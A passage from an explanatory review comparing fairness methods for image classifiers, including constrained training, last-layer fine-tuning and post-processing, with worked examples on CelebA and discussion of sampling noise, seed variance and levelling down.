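Constrained training had the better equalized-odds score on six of the seven datasets. The exception was Waterbirds, where last-layer retraining did much better on both measures. Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may be too easy a test of fairness, because the link between birds and backgrounds is simpler to correct than most disparities between people.

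This does not directly contradict Mao and colleagues. Wavy hair is more common than blond hair, so the rarest group is probably larger, which leaves less imbalance to correct. Deep feature reweighting also lacks the fairness penalty that Mao and colleagues added. The benchmark does show that constrained training can reduce equalized-odds gaps on new data when researchers tune it carefully.

GapReg improved fairness, but on the test data it lowered performance for both demographic groups on five of the seven datasets, compared with a well-tuned standard network. Deep feature reweighting improved performance for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the seven test sets. Developers usually fit its last layer to validation data, and if Tan and colleagues did the same, their validation results measured performance on data the model had already been fitted to.

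### How balancing changes each metric

Balancing a dataset can change the measured disparity even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier has the following invented accuracies on the four groups in the CelebA test set:

| Group | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | 60% |
| Other men | 7,535 | 98% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 90% |
| Other women | 9,767 | 94% |

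On the ordinary test set, the classifier gets 97.1% of the men and 93.2% of the women right. In a balanced version, half of the men and half of the women are blond, so the expected figures are (60 + 98)/2 = 79% for men and (90 + 94)/2 = 92% for women. The other metrics follow in the same way:

| Metric | Ordinary test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 85.5% |
| Equalized-odds difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |
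| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy-equality difference | 0.04, women worse off | 0.13, men worse off |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Equalized odds and worst-group accuracy use error rates within each of the four groups. Randomly discarding pictures from a group makes its error rate noisier but does not change it on average. The accuracy-equality difference combines blond and non-blond people, so it depends on how many there are of each. In this example, balancing makes this difference three times larger and reverses its direction.

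Penalising unequal accuracy on a balanced set is therefore different from aiming for equal accuracy on ordinary data. If the four accuracies in the first table were 80%, 96%, 84% and 92%, both sexes would have 88% accuracy on a balanced set. On the ordinary test set, the error rate would be 4.4% for men and 9.6% for women, a difference of 0.05, which is close to the 0.049 that Mao and colleagues measured for constrained training.

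The paper's last-layer method avoided this problem, with a difference of 0.009 on the fitting data and 0.003 on the test set. Both differences can be small when the four groups have similar accuracies, but a developer who balances the data should still check the difference on data with ordinary group proportions.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of the reproducibility of fairness audits, cites research in which the same model received very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices.

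### The 180 blond men in the test set

If a group has *n* people and the classifier's true accuracy on such people is *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the 180 blond men, the standard error of the true positive rate *p* is largest when *p* is 0.5, at 0.037. For the 2,480 blond women it is at most 0.010, so the gap between the two rates has a standard error of at most 0.039.

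Averaging over twenty training runs does not reduce this error because all twenty networks are tested on the same 180 men. If the photographs happen to be unusually easy, they are probably easy for every network. More runs give a better estimate of the average result on those photographs, but finding out how well that result applies to other blond men requires more photographs.

This kind of noise is too small to explain the main result, the drop in equalized-odds difference from 0.499 to 0.107. If blond men account for the difference and the results for blond women are similar, the drop corresponds to about 70 more blond men classified correctly.

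The ranking of the last-layer methods is less certain. Adding the balanced set to the penalty lowered the difference from 0.153 to 0.107, which is equivalent to about eight of the 180 blond men. The standard error of that comparison depends on how many blond men the two methods classify differently, which Mao and colleagues do not report. If the number were 20, the standard error would be about √20/180 = 0.025, and the improvement would be less than two standard errors.

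Noise also makes small gaps look larger, because an equalized-odds difference cannot be negative. A classifier that is right 80% of the time for both blond men and blond women would still show an average difference of about 0.025 on a test set of this size. On the UTKFace test set, which includes 619 women over 35, a classifier with no true gap and similar accuracy to the networks in the study would show about 0.02. The best last-layer method's result of 0.026 is therefore close to what would be expected with no true gap.

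Sampling error does not cover differences in how researchers run a method. In a later experiment on which layers to fine-tune, Mao and colleagues again report results for last-layer fine-tuning on the balanced CelebA set with the equalized-odds penalty. The equalized-odds difference is almost unchanged at 0.109, but weighted accuracy is 0.863 instead of 0.892. The method appears identical, so some unreported setting probably changed. This 2.9-point difference is larger than the 2.2-point accuracy loss in their main comparison.

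### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same network with a different random seed can also change its fairness. The seed determines, for example, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Savani and colleagues trained networks with ten seeds on each of three datasets and compared the variation in accuracy and bias. The table shows means and standard deviations. The gap is the signed difference in true positive rates.

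| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.855 ± 0.002 | −0.082 ± 0.017 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 0.901 ± 0.002 | −0.009 ± 0.051 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.669 ± 0.006 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

On the bank data, the standard deviation of the gap was about 25 times that of accuracy. The average gap was close to zero, but individual networks could favour either age group by several percentage points. A developer who trained one network might conclude that it was biased against younger customers, biased against older ones, or fair, depending only on the seed.

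Fine-tuning can add variation. In Savani and colleagues' CelebA experiments, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.819 to 0.830 for three original networks, and from 0.750 to 0.889 after layer-wise optimisation.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness to the order of the training examples. They trained 50 networks with the same order but different starting weights, and 50 more with the same starting weights but different orders. One task was to predict smiling in CelebA from features extracted by a pretrained ResNet-50. When the order was the same, the networks' fairness rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.92. When only the starting weights were the same, the correlation was 0.01.

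Rare groups are the most sensitive to this randomness. On US census income data, the network's predictions for high-earning women, the smallest group, were almost twice as likely to change during later training as its predictions for any other group. Overall accuracy stayed stable because changes in one direction largely offset changes in the other.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that fairness depends heavily on the most recent training batches. They trained existing networks for one more pass through the data, ordered so that the final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This pass reduced the disparity about as much as some established mitigation methods. When the final batches contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the disparity increased.

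This helps explain why brief balanced fine-tuning can have such a large effect, as it did here with no layers frozen. It also means stopping a few batches earlier or later can change a network's measured fairness.

Mao and colleagues avoided this source of noise by using all the fitting data at every step when they retrained the last layer. They do not report how much their results varied across the twenty runs or whether they trained a new representation for each one. Still, averaging twenty runs removes much of the variation. Even if the equalized-odds difference had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, as the gap did in the bank data, the standard error of the average would be only 0.011.

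Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied about as much between the later passes of one training run as it did across 200 separate runs. Developers who cannot do twenty runs may therefore be able to estimate the variation by measuring a single network's fairness after each of its final passes.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from a speech recognition model fine-tuned with six seeds from identical starting weights. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% interval, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

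Ginjala and colleagues also showed that test-set noise and seed noise need different remedies. When they enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for a measure of disparity between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. Fine-tuning on about twice as much data, from more varied recordings, greatly reduced the variation between seeds on most measures.

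Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 points on new recordings similar to the fine-tuning data. On a more varied public collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the similar recordings did worst. The study covers one family of speech models, so the exact ratios may not apply to image classifiers, but it confirms that starting from the same trained network does not guarantee the same fairness after fine-tuning.

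## Can fine-tuning reach everything that constrained training can?

Constrained training influences what a network learns in every layer, whereas fine-tuning starts from the features learned in standard training. If those features have lost information that a fair classifier needs, adjusting the outputs or the last layer cannot recover it. The CelebA experiments in which last-layer fine-tuning outperformed constrained training do not show whether this happens in practice, because the constrained network had badly overfitted.

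### When correcting the output fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which the useful information does disappear. Restated in terms of hair colour, with its one free parameter set to 0.1, the example has 1,000 people, half of them blond. Of the blond people, 90% are women, and of the others, 90% are men. A rough hair detector classifies 80% of the people in every group correctly.

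| Group | People | Detector reports "blond" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 450 | 360 |
| Blond men | 50 | 40 |
| Non-blond women | 50 | 10 |
| Non-blond men | 450 | 90 |

A classifier trained only for accuracy makes no use of the detector. Most men the detector reports as blond are not blond (90 against 40), and most women it reports as not blond are blond (also 90 against 40). The most accurate rule is therefore to call every woman blond and every man not blond, which is right for 900 people. That rule has an equalized-odds difference of 1, the worst possible.

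Suppose a developer corrects this classifier using only its output and each person's sex. The output matches sex exactly, so the developer can choose only how often to answer "blond" for women and how often for men. Equalized odds requires those two rates to be the same. Everyone then has the same chance of being labeled "blond", and 500 people are classified correctly. The hair detector alone would have classified 800 correctly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes.

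The failure depends on the classifier giving only a yes or a no. If it gave probabilities, they would be 97% for women the detector flags, 69% for other women, 31% for flagged men and 3% for other men. The developer could then recover the detector's answers exactly by setting thresholds of 80% for women and 20% for men. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that, in general, if the scores are the best possible under squared loss, correcting them gives a fair classifier at least as accurate as any that constrained training could find.

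Woodworth and colleagues reply that nobody can learn perfect scores from a finite dataset, and that even squared loss fails when the model is restricted. Suppose a linear model may use only one feature. Using sex gives the lowest mean squared error, 0.09, but correcting that model for fairness again leaves a constant prediction, with an error of 0.25. A model that used the detector instead would be fair with an error of 0.16.

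They conclude that fairness has to be part of the learning process. But the proof covers only corrections based on the output and the sensitive attribute. Fine-tuning also uses the input, or at least the representation, and if the detector's output is still present in the features, a new last layer can use it. Their own procedure combines the two approaches by training under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting the outputs using the other half.

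### When a later correction gives the same answer

The best theoretical argument for the other side comes from Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*. Their method leaves the trained model alone and adds a correction to its score:

new score = original score + correction(input)

The developer trains the correction to minimise

distance from the original predictions + *λ* × fairness penalty

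where the penalty can come from any constrained-training method. Ţifrea and colleagues call this post-processing because the original weights do not change. However, the correction reads the person's input data, unlike the corrections in Woodworth's example, and it does not need the sensitive attribute once the classifier is in use.

They prove that for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, this objective has the same solution as constrained training. The proof is short for squared loss. Let *y* be the label, *b* the original model's prediction and *f* the prediction of any other linear model on the same features. Then

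mean of (*f* − *y*)² = mean of (*f* − *b*)² + mean of (*b* − *y*)² + 2 × mean of (*f* − *b*)(*b* − *y*)

The last term is zero. Because both models are linear, *f* − *b* is a weighted sum of the features. The original model's errors, *b* − *y*, average to zero when multiplied by any feature, since otherwise a change to that feature's weight would have reduced the loss further. The middle term does not depend on *f*. This leaves

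prediction loss of *f* = distance of *f* from the original model + a constant

For instance, suppose two examples have labels 2 and 4, and a model predicts one number for both. Standard training picks 3, with a loss of 1. Predicting 3.5 gives a loss of (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25, which is the loss at 3 plus the squared distance from 3 (1 + 0.25). When the same fairness penalty is added to both sides of the equation, the same *f* minimizes both, so constrained training and the later correction give the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness at every value of *λ*.

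This does not contradict Woodworth and colleagues, whose linear example limits how many features the model may use or how large its weights may be. The original model's errors can then still be related to a feature it left out, so the last term is no longer zero.

The proof does not cover deep networks either. When the weights of a deep network change, its features change too, so *f* − *b* is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. If the network fits its training data perfectly, *b* equals *y* on every training example and the two objectives are identical. But even then, identical objectives no longer imply identical classifiers, because many different networks can produce the same outputs on the training data and different outputs on new data.

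The proof does apply to the last layer alone, because that layer is a generalised linear model when the representation is frozen. Adding a fairness penalty when the layer is first trained gives the same result as correcting the layer afterwards, provided the data are the same. Whether constrained training would have produced a better representation remains in dispute.

To test how far the result extends, Ţifrea and colleagues took several constrained-training methods, including MinDiff, and built a corresponding correction for each. In some experiments the base model was a three-layer network and the correction was only linear. Over ten runs with different seeds, constrained training and correction had similar trade-off curves on every dataset, for false positive gaps, demographic parity and equalized odds. Producing a full MinDiff curve on Adult took 85.4 minutes with constrained training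 and 11.7 minutes with corrections, including the time to train the base model.

On Adult, even among people of the same sex, the learned correction was strongly related to marital status and family relationship, which help to predict income, so it was more than a fixed bonus for one sex. This may be why the corrections also did well against FairProjection, a leading post-processing method that treats each demographic group separately. With random forests as base models, they reduced the equalized-odds gap by a further 32% to 53% on four datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

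All these datasets are tables with a modest number of columns. A linear correction can use a column such as marital status directly, but it cannot extract hair colour from raw pixels, so the matching curves are weak evidence that the curves would also match on photographs.

### Comparing methods at the same level of fairness

A comparison of two methods can be misleading if one starts from a better model or leaves a larger gap in error rates between groups. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that both problems have distorted earlier studies. Developers usually apply post-processing until the error rates match exactly, whereas constrained training tends to stop at an approximate match, which reduces accuracy less.

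Cruz and Hardt compare such models by reversing the fairness correction, which they call "unprocessing". They take a fairness-constrained model and choose a threshold for each demographic group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard model has 82% accuracy and an equalized-odds difference of 0.20, while a constrained model has 80% accuracy and a difference of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to only 81%, its underlying scores are worse than the standard model's. Setting group thresholds on the standard model to allow the same difference of 0.05 should then give at least 80% accuracy.

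They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million people each. On every dataset, they compared 20 methods or combinations of methods, each with 50 random settings. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and set its group thresholds for a range of permitted gaps. At every level of equalized odds, this model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

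The result doesn't entirely favor standard training, because on three of the five main census tasks the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may sometimes produce better scores because they use far more computation. Training with one of them took about ten times as long as training the ordinary version of the same model.

Cruz and Hardt write that Woodworth's counterexamples did not seem to arise in their data, possibly because the best models for tabular data produce scores close to the ideal ones. They did not test images or text. An overfitted network's scores on CelebA are probably much further from the ideal.

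Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, bring group thresholds into last-layer fine-tuning. They freeze the encoder, reduce its output to two numbers, and train a small final layer with a separate constant for each demographic group. Changing only the constants is the same as setting group thresholds, so the method can do everything thresholds can and also change how it combines the features. They prove that when the method satisfies equalized odds exactly, it is more accurate than the older technique of randomly flipping some predictions, under a mild assumption about the shape of the error curves.

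Chai and colleagues also estimate the best accuracy that any fairness method could achieve with a given network. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, their retrained layer came at least as close to this bound as the other methods they tried. For equalized odds, the bound hardly falls as the permitted gap between groups shrinks, which they take as evidence that satisfying the metric does not inherently reduce accuracy. The bound stays flat partly because their calculation limits the number of correct predictions in each demographic group but lets the classifier trade false positives for false negatives freely, which real classifiers cannot do. Their comparison also includes only post-processing and last-layer methods, so it does not show whether constrained training would have come closer.

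### Does the frozen representation hold enough?

A frozen representation limits how accurate a classifier can be when its fairness gap is small. It doesn't prevent the gap from being small, since even a useless classifier can have no gap.

The hair-only test by Mao and colleagues suggests that the limit is not severe on CelebA. An ordinary network with a retrained last layer reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy and 87.8% average accuracy. In the same test, a network that had learned its representation from a balanced sample reached 82.7% and 84.3%. So training on imbalanced data did not keep the network from learning about hair, and the larger number of pictures may have helped.

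The difference between the two networks is uncertain because the smallest test group may have had as few as 107 images, which would give each accuracy a standard error of over three percentage points. The hair images also came from training pictures. The ordinary network had trained on all of those pictures, with the faces included, while the balanced network had trained on only a small fraction of them. The 86.3% may therefore overstate accuracy on new people.

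Mao and colleagues also ran experiments with an ImageNet representation, whose features were not learned from the task. On UTKFace, with the balanced set and the equalized-odds penalty, the test gap was 0.033, almost as small as with a representation trained on UTKFace itself, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 68.2%. Most of that loss came from the ImageNet features, which were less useful for predicting age. Even without the penalty, accuracy was only 70.2%. These experiments did not include constrained training, so they do not show how much better a network could do if it learned its features under a constraint.

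A more direct test is to train other layers and see whether the results improve. ResNet-18 has an input layer, four blocks of layers and a last layer. Mao and colleagues trained one of these parts at a time on the balanced CelebA set and froze the rest, so the last layer kept its original weights when they trained a different part. The first two columns of results come from training with the equalized-odds penalty, and the third from training with the worst-group objective.

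| Part trained | Equalized-odds difference | Weighted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.182 | 0.916 | 42.3% |
| Block 1 | 0.071 | 0.903 | 86.0% |
| Block 2 | 0.081 | 0.896 | 83.3% |
| Block 3 | 0.084 | 0.883 | 81.2% |
| Block 4 | 0.135 | 0.883 | 77.0% |
| Last layer | 0.109 | 0.863 | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning block 1, which changes the early features, produced a fairer and more accurate model than fine-tuning the last layer, which reweights the final features. It also beat the better last-layer results from the main comparison on all three measures.

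The number of trainable weights does not explain the pattern. Block 4 did worse than the other three blocks even though it contains most of the network's 11 million weights, while block 1 has only about 148,000. Auto-RGN, an automatic method for choosing which layers to train, did not beat block 1 on equalized odds or worst-group accuracy.

These results come from one dataset, and picking the best of several options on the test set overstates the winner's performance. Block 1's advantage over the main last-layer result is equivalent to about six of the 180 blond men on equalized odds and ten on worst-group accuracy. Block 1 and the last layer were almost the same on accuracy equality, with differences of 0.010 and 0.009. The experiment is a reason to try an early block when the whole network is available, but it is not enough to recommend block 1 in general.

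### An extra layer that adds nothing new

Sulaiman and Roy (2024), in *The Fairness Stitch*, make a stronger claim against last-layer fine-tuning. They freeze every layer of a trained ResNet-18 and insert a new linear layer just before the last one. They train only this "stitch", using the same balanced sets and penalties as Mao and colleagues. The table compares the test results with those from their own runs of last-layer fine-tuning. Balanced accuracy comes from the runs with the equalized-odds penalty.

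| Dataset and method | Equalized-odds difference | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, last layer | 0.110 | 0.876 | 80.0% |
| CelebA, stitch | 0.081 | 0.874 | 81.1% |
| UTKFace, last layer | 0.062 | 0.796 | 73.9% |
| UTKFace, stitch | 0.058 | 0.793 | 74.4% |

Sulaiman and Roy present this as evidence that the last layer is the wrong place to remove bias, and that it must be frozen to get the best balance between fairness and performance. The mathematics does not support this explanation. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so a retrained last layer can compute everything the stitched network can.

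The earlier two-feature network illustrates this. Its last layer was 4*h* + 3*s* − 4.5, where *h* stands for blond hair and *s* for a feminine face. A stitch could leave *h* unchanged and replace *s* with the constant 5/6. The frozen last layer would then compute 4*h* + 2.5 − 4.5 = 4*h* − 2, the same classifier that retraining the last layer gave.

If the two methods can express the same classifiers, their results must differ because of how training searches among those classifiers. This is possible because, with 512 features, the stitch has about 263,000 weights and a last layer has 1,026, so gradient descent and weight decay take a different path. On the balanced CelebA set, last-layer fine-tuning had a smaller gap than the stitch (0.015 against 0.026), but on the test set the stitch had the smaller gap, so it may have overfitted less.

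Chance is an equally good explanation. The difference of 0.029 on CelebA corresponds to about five blond men, and Sulaiman and Roy do not report how much results vary between runs. They used validation data to select the best of 1,000 passes, but the balanced set already contained every blond man in that data.

In his doctoral thesis, *From Data to Fair Decisions*, Sulaiman (2026) puts the claim more cautiously, writing that debiasing "may require" a change before the last layer. The block-by-block experiment is better evidence for that version, because the blocks contain non-linear steps and training them can produce new features. Sulaiman and Roy leave non-linear stitches to future work.

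### Constrained networks that learn to tell the sexes apart

Constrained training for demographic parity can add information about sex to the representation, although one might expect its advantage to come from removing that information. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (NeurIPS 2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared difference between two demographic groups' average predicted probabilities. They used each of nine attributes, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", in turn as the label and the sensitive attribute, giving 72 pairs, and tried 12 penalty weights for each pair. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from its representation.

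In 71 of the 72 pairs, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the task was to predict whether CelebA's labellers had called a person attractive, a linear classifier could recover sex from the most strongly constrained networks with 98% accuracy, more than eight percentage points higher than without the penalty.

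The reason is that demographic parity requires a classifier to label equal shares of men and women blond. A much larger share of women than men in CelebA are blond, so the classifier has to accept weaker evidence of blond hair from men. The easiest way to do this is to infer each person's sex and adjust the score. In effect, the network learns to apply a separate threshold to each sex, as post-processing does explicitly.

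Lohaus and colleagues tested this by building such a classifier deliberately. They trained a network with two final layers on the same representation, one predicting the label and the other the sensitive attribute. After training, they combined the two scores:

fair score = label score + *a*₁ × attribute score + *a*₂

Both scores are linear in the features, so the sum is too, and the result fits into one ordinary last layer. A search on validation data finds the values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ that give the highest accuracy for a permitted gap.

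On the attractiveness task, this combination could reproduce a constrained network's decisions about as well as a second constrained network trained with a different random seed. Subtracting a multiple of the attribute score from the constrained network's score also recovered the decisions of an unconstrained one. For the fairest networks, replacing a person's attribute score with one typical of the other sex changed up to 30% of the decisions, compared with about 7% for retraining with a new seed.

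The two-part network was also easier to control. The researchers used each method to try to cut the demographic parity gap by 50% on eight tasks, and then by 80%. The combined scores met both targets on all eight tasks. Constrained training with the penalty met the 50% target on five tasks and the 80% target on only one. Where both methods met a target, their accuracy was usually similar.

These results favour fine-tuning. If a constrained network behaves like a standard one with a term for sex added to its score, then changing the last layer can achieve the same thing, as long as the representation encodes both sex and the label. However, Lohaus and colleagues trained the representation to predict sex as well as the label, so it did not come from standard training alone. They also studied demographic parity, where knowing a person's sex helps, whereas equalized odds on the hair task mostly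 requires the classifier to stop using sex as evidence.

The finding also weakens a common argument for constrained training, that it applies the same rule to everyone because the model doesn't take sex as an input. US employment law forbids using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, and Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers race or sex and shifts its scores accordingly may break this law just as explicit group thresholds do.

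### Training features for later correction

If the representation determines how much a later correction reduces accuracy, a developer can train the representation with that correction in mind. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, June 2026) presents such a method. The correction gives each demographic group its own threshold, and a quick search finds the thresholds that keep the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit. The method's new training objective adds to the prediction loss a penalty on the distance between people's scores and the fairest threshold. The penalty applies only to scores between that threshold and the ordinary one, because the correction can change results only for people with those scores.

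Suppose, for example, that demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.70 for women instead of 0.50. A woman with a 0.69 probability of being blond is then labelled "not blond", which has a 31% chance of being right. If the developer relaxes the threshold to 0.68, her label changes and the chance rises to 69%. For a woman at 0.51, the developer has to lower the threshold almost to 0.50 to change her label, and the chance rises by only two points. A small relaxation therefore recovers a lot of accuracy when scores lie close to the fairest threshold.

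Sakata and Fukuchi prove a general form of this. The accuracy at any permitted gap equals the accuracy at zero gap plus the sum of |2*p* − 1| over everyone whose label changes, where *p* is the person's probability. The theorem also implies that, while the threshold stays at 0.70, the woman at 0.69 is more likely to be misclassified than the woman at 0.51. The argument explains why accuracy recovers quickly once the developer allows some disparity, but not why it should be high when the developer allows none. The case for high accuracy with no disparity rests on the prediction loss and on experiments.

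Sakata and Fukuchi trained one model per run and evaluated it at ten fairness settings without retraining. They compared it with two constrained methods, EPO and FairBiNN, which train a new network for each setting, and with FairBayes, which uses the same thresholds on ordinary features. They summarised each trade-off curve by its hypervolume, the area of the combinations of accuracy and disparity that the method equals or beats. A larger hypervolume is better, and the figures are averages over five runs.

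| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | FairBayes | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

The new features beat ordinary ones on all four datasets, though on Adult the difference was less than half a standard deviation. Compared with constrained training, the new method did better on CelebA and Adult, but FairBiNN did better on UTKFace and COMPAS. The COMPAS ranking is not reliable because the standard deviations ranged from 0.04 to 0.08. On a second measure, which penalises poor results at any setting, the new method was best on every dataset.

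The large improvement on CelebA shows that the choice of features can matter a great deal even when the correction stays the same. FairBayes started from features trained only for prediction and did worse than EPO on that dataset, while the same thresholds on purpose-built features did better. However, this approach requires the developer to plan for fairness before training, and the finished classifier needs each person's sensitive attribute. The method also handles only two demographic groups and two labels, and Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended it to equalized odds.

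## Who bears the cost, and what happens to people the method did not target?

A smaller gap between two demographic groups does not show who gained and who lost. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 92% of men and 82% of women. Each of the hypothetical changes below cuts the gap from 10 percentage points to 4.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 92% | 82% | 10 |
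| Only women gain | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Women gain, men lose | 89% | 85% | 4 |
| Only men lose | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Both lose | 80% | 76% | 4 |

In the last two rows, the classifier is fairer by the metric but no better for women. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality reached by making the better-off worse off.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and several other existing methods on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Averaged over 13 prediction tasks, every method lowered accuracy for the sex that was already worse off, and all but one also lowered true positive rates.

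Their explanation splits each group's error into three parts. Noise comes from inconsistent labels, bias from a model too simple to fit the data, and variance from the particular training sample the model happened to see. The gap is then

gap = |(noise + bias + variance for women) − (noise + bias + variance for men)|

A large network fits its training data, so its statistical bias is close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues treat noise as zero because most image datasets keep only one label per picture. That leaves the difference in variance between groups as the source of fairness overfitting. A method can still shrink the gap between groups on new data by making predictions worse for everyone.

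The zero-noise assumption is doubtful for CelebA, whose hair labels often contradict each other on duplicate faces. Accuracy by sex can also hide a gain for a small group. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold for men cut their overall accuracy from 92% to 84% but raised the share of blond men the classifier found from 50% to 90%. Such gains are unlikely to explain most of the CelebA results, because true positive rates fell.

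Levelling down can also happen without overfitting. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to developers picking the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness metric, which requires two rates to be equal but does not set their level.

Suppose a screening test detects a disease in 90% of ill men and 80% of ill women, with each group's threshold set for the highest accuracy. Near those thresholds, the loss of accuracy grows roughly with the square of the change in the detection rate. If the groups are the same size, moving both rates by 5 points loses 5² + 5² = 50 units of accuracy, while raising only the women's rate by 10 points loses 10² = 100. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is therefore to set both at 85%, which means the test misses 15% of ill men instead of 10%.

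The paper names two broad exceptions: when model selection fails, and when the model is not expressive enough to treat the groups differently. The second rarely applies to photographs of faces, because a network can infer sex from them.

### Can the worse-off gain without others losing?

Zietlow and colleagues' own remedy, g-SMOTE, creates more varied training pictures. It blends a picture with several similar ones that have the same label, inside an image generator, and adds the result to the training data. An adaptive version tests the model on held-out data after each training step and creates new pictures for the group on which it performs worst.

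With 10,000 training pictures and two groups, men and women, the adaptive version raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the model that was more accurate for the worse-off sex. With 160,000 pictures and four groups defined by label and sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

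The 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues tested directly for harm. For each method, they used validation data to find models that beat a well-tuned standard network for both demographic groups, and chose the one with the smallest gap between the groups. If no model beat it for both groups, they accepted one that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense. If there was no such model either, they chose the one closest to the standard network. The table counts the outcomes on the test data of seven datasets.

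| Method | Both gain | Only worse-off gain | Both lose | Only better-off gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-group objective | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations and shifts, to the training images. It is not a fairness method and needs no sensitive-attribute labels. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels.

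Some of the gains in RandAugment's perfect record are very small. On CelebA, the worse-off sex's accuracy rose by 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.23 across runs of the standard network. On HAM10000, the worse-off age group's AUC was 84.67 both with and without RandAugment. The largest gain, 1.8 points, was on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin-disease images with skin type as the sensitive attribute. RandAugment narrowed the performance gap between groups on only two of the seven datasets, so it mostly made the classifier better for everyone without making the groups more equal.

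GapReg, a form of constrained training, helped the worse-off group on two datasets. Deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method, helped that group on three. Its effect on the group ranged from a gain of 4.9 points on Waterbirds to a loss of 3.9 points on FairFace, where sex is the sensitive attribute and the task is to classify faces by race. Freezing the representation therefore does not prevent levelling down.

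This appears to be the only direct comparison of the two approaches on this question, but it leaves out the fairness penalty that Mao and colleagues added to last-layer retraining. It also reports results by demographic group, which could hide a gain for a group as small as blond men.

Training the whole network for fairness does not always lead to levelling down. FSCL first trains the representation to place examples with the same label close together, whatever their demographic group, and then trains a classifier on that representation. It helped the worse-off group on five datasets, more than any other fairness method in the table.

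### Removing sex from the features

Cherepanova and colleagues tried to make a face-recognition network fairer by removing information about sex from its features. They added a small network on top of a trained ResNet-152. They trained a critic to predict each person's sex from the new features, and trained the added network to keep people recognisable while making the critic predict the same sex for everyone. In one version, the added network altered men's features so that the critic would classify them as women, and in the other it altered women's features so that the critic would classify them as men. The table shows accuracy on people who were not in the training data.

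| Features altered | Penalty weight | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 |
| Men's | 1 | 92.1% | 88.8% | 3.3 |
| Men's | 3 | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Women's | 1 | 93.6% | 87.3% | 6.3 |
| Women's | 3 | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 |

Altering men's features cut the accuracy gap between men and women by more than half, but only because men's accuracy fell by 6.4 points while women's fell by 3.6. When the method altered women's features instead, both sexes lost accuracy and the gap nearly doubled.

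Which sex the method harms can depend on which is the majority in the dataset. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that a critic with no useful information does best by always predicting the majority sex, which is female in CelebA. The added network can then increase the critic's error only by distorting the features of men. If the dataset had more men than women, the same method would distort the features of women, who were already worse off.

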